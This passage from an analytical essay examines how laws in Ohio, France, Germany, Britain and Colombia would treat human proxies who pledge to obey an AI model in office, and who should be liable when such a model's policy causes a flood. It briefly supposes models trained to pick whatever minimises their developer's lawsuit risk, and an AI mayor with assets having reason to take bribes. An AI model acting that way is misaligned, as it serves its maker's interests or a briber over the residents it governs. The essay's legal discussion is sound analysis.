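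AI Frontiers expects little immediate effect, because AI systems have no legal rights in those states now. The laws mainly stop judges from recognising any in future. They would change even less for elections, because a model would need much more than legal personhood to appear on a ballot. A company, for example, is a legal person that can own land and go to court, but it can't run for mayor.

Newer bills go into more detail about what an AI system may not do. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, introduced by Representative Thaddeus Claggett, would bar AI systems from marrying, owning property, or serving as an officer, director or manager "within any corporation, partnership, or other legal entity". The bill doesn't mention public office, but an Ohio city is a municipal corporation, so a lawyer could argue that its mayor is an officer of a corporation and that the ban applies. The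 references to directors and partnerships suggest that Claggett had businesses in mind. A court would probably never need to decide, since ordinary eligibility rules would already exclude an AI system.

These provisions determine whether a model can be a candidate, a legal person or a company officer. None of them stops a person from acting as a model's proxy. Miller would have met the legal requirements in Cheyenne because he was a qualified elector with a birth certificate, and the law did not restrict where he got his opinions.

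Ohio's bill might still affect a proxy indirectly, through its liability rules. It makes the owner or user of an AI system responsible for harm caused by the system's output or recommendations. "Owner" includes anyone who controls or operates the system, and owners must properly oversee it wherever its outputs could affect people's welfare, property or safety. Under a law like that, Miller's promise never to second-guess VIC would look a lot like an admission of negligence. But most bad political decisions don't cause the kind of harm that someone can sue over. A town that closes its only library, for example, has probably broken no law. Officials also often have immunity from lawsuits over policy, so the residents would usually have to wait for an election.

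### Whether anyone could enforce a promise to obey

Some constitutions address representatives who promise to take orders, because voters and parties were extracting such promises long before computers. Article 27 of the French constitution voids any binding mandate and makes a member's right to vote personal. Article 38 of Germany's Basic Law describes members of the Bundestag as representatives of the whole people, "not bound by orders or instructions", and responsible only to their conscience. Both provisions fit Burke's view that representatives should use their own judgment.

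These rules mostly remove the legal force of a human proxy's promise, without forbidding the proxy to keep it. A French deputy who has promised to vote as a chatbot directs can do so at every vote, just as she could follow her party every time. If she changes her mind, no court will hold her to her word. Because voting is personal, she could not stay at home and let the software vote for her, but she could sit in the chamber and press the button it recommended.

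A lawyer might argue that a German member of parliament who obeys a model without thinking is not following her conscience. She could reply that she obeys it as a matter of conscience, because it has read the bill more thoroughly than she has. To reject this answer, a court would have to examine her motives, which judges have good reason to avoid.

The German Greens could not legally enforce such a promise. They entered the Bundestag in 1983 with a rule that their members would give up their seats to successors halfway through the term. Most did so in 1985. Petra Kelly, the party's best-known member, refused, and the party had no legal way to take her seat. A party that ran candidates on a promise to obey its model would be in the same position. It could expel a disobedient member and refuse to nominate her again, but until the next election she would keep the seat and vote as she liked.

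Britain has no equivalent article, but in 1947 the House of Commons resolved that members should not make contracts with outside bodies that limit their freedom to act in Parliament. Steve Endacott could promise the voters of Brighton that he would follow AI Steve's validators. If he had won and then signed a contract with them to do so, he would probably have broken that rule.

Digital twins would conflict with these provisions more readily than human proxies, who obey by choice. A law that forced each German member to vote as the constituents' twins had voted would plainly contradict Article 38. The Bundestag could use Hidalgo's scheme for advice under the present constitution, but making the twins' votes binding on members would require an amendment.

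Colombia is an exception for mayors and governors. Under Article 259 of its constitution, the programme a candidate for either office registers is a mandate from the people who elect them, and voters can try to recall one who ignores it. The rule does not cover Congress, where Gaitana's two candidates were seeking seats. But if election officials accepted "I will follow Gaitana's count" as a mayoral programme, voters could recall a mayor who stopped following it. Recall also has an advantage over a contract, because voters could forgive a mayor who had departed from the count to prevent a flood.

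Mayors also make decisions about particular people, such as who gets a licence, and the law can be stricter about these. English courts can overturn such a decision if the official in charge let somebody else make it. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a judge quashed the housing minister's refusal to let a company dig for gravel on farmland, because the housing minister had in effect left the choice to the minister of agriculture. A shopkeeper who lost her licence because the mayor's chatbot recommended it would have a good case under the same rule.

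That kind of challenge addresses one decision at a time, and only after the decision has harmed someone. A careful proxy could also protect himself by writing his own paragraph before agreeing with the model. Maggy Krell's planned amendment in California would apply a similar idea to lawmaking.

### Who should answer for the flood

If the law can't stop people from acting as proxies for a model, it can at least make clear who is to blame for what they do. The proxy is the obvious choice because he signed the budget that cut spending on the drains, everyone knows his name, and he is already responsible under existing rules. But he may have understood the decision less than anyone else involved, and replacing him with another proxy for the same model would leave the drains blocked.

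Blaming the human proxy would still do some good. If he knows he will be blamed for a flood, he has a strong reason to read the drainage report, and sooner or later he will overrule the model and stop being a proxy. Holding him fully responsible would work mainly by making people unwilling to take the job on Miller's terms.

The developer controls far more of the model's behaviour and has far more money. If an update made the model ignore rare disasters and the company told nobody, the company deserves much of the blame. Ohio's bill would hold developers liable for harm caused by a design defect, but not for harm caused only by the owner's misuse. A political choice isn't a defect, however. The model may have funded a bus line instead of drainage, for reasons that half the town agrees with. If courts held companies liable for such choices, some companies would ban political use. Others would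 train their models to choose whatever was least likely to lead to a lawsuit, so the company's legal risk would determine the town's drainage policy.

A party is in some ways the best choice of whom to hold to account. It picks the model, writes the instructions and chooses the person who sits in the seat. It also expects to contest the next election, so it has the fear of defeat that the model lacks. If the AI Party's member in Kosaka had caused a disaster by following a model, voters in Tokyo could have held it against the party's candidates there. Voters already judge human politicians they know little about in roughly this way, by their party.

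The threat of losing future elections restrains only a party that plans to contest them. Miller and Endacott both ran without such a party, and a party made up of one person and a subscription to a language model can dissolve right after a disaster. Election law could require whoever operates a candidate's model to register, publish its instructions and put down a deposit, which they would forfeit if they changed the instructions in secret. These rules would burden small campaigns, as do most measures that make someone answerable to voters.

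Those involved should probably each be responsible for what they control. The party or operator would answer to voters for choosing the model and for the instructions it gave the model. The proxy would answer for signing things he should have questioned, and the developer for defects and undisclosed changes. Assigning responsibility this way depends on the stored versions and documents that let investigators rerun a decision. Without those, each can blame the others, and the owners of 200 flooded homes cannot tell who is right.

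### Making the model itself liable

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have suggested letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts, so that the law can hold the systems themselves to account. AI Frontiers sets out the reasoning. An agent might act so independently that nobody can show that any particular person was negligent. If the agent had assets, a court could take them away. An agent with goals of its own would need money or computing power to pursue them, so the prospect of losing these resources could affect what it did, whether or not it was conscious. Fines influence companies, which aren't conscious, although they do so through the people who run them.

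This might supply the missing cost for an AI mayor, but it could also protect the company behind the model. Suppose the floods cause $20 million of damage and the mayor owns $100,000. If the law treats the mayor as the only wrongdoer, each of the 200 households gets $500 for an average loss of $100,000, and the developer pays nothing. Oklahoma's House of Representatives voted 94 to 2 in March 2026 for a bill whose sponsor wanted to prevent companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", according to The Regulatory Review. Ohio's bill would void any attempt to hold an AI system liable.

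A more careful law could hold the model liable in addition to the company, or require the model's operator to buy insurance. AI Frontiers agrees that lawmakers would have to make sure companies still took responsibility, and doubts that today's language models should have any legal status. It objects to the blanket bans because they also rule out narrow kinds of status that might prove useful. For politics, it would prefer specific prohibitions, such as a ban on voting by AI systems, since a company could create any number of voting "persons" by copying a model.

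Giving an AI mayor property would also undo one of the promoters' main arguments, that nobody could bribe a chatbot because it had no use for money. A model that a fine could deter would also have a reason to take a bribe. Fines also punish only breaches of the law, and most of what voters complain about is legal. A court could make the mayor pay for breaking a procurement rule, but if it lawfully chose the bus line over the drains, it would owe the flooded households nothing, and they could only vote against it.
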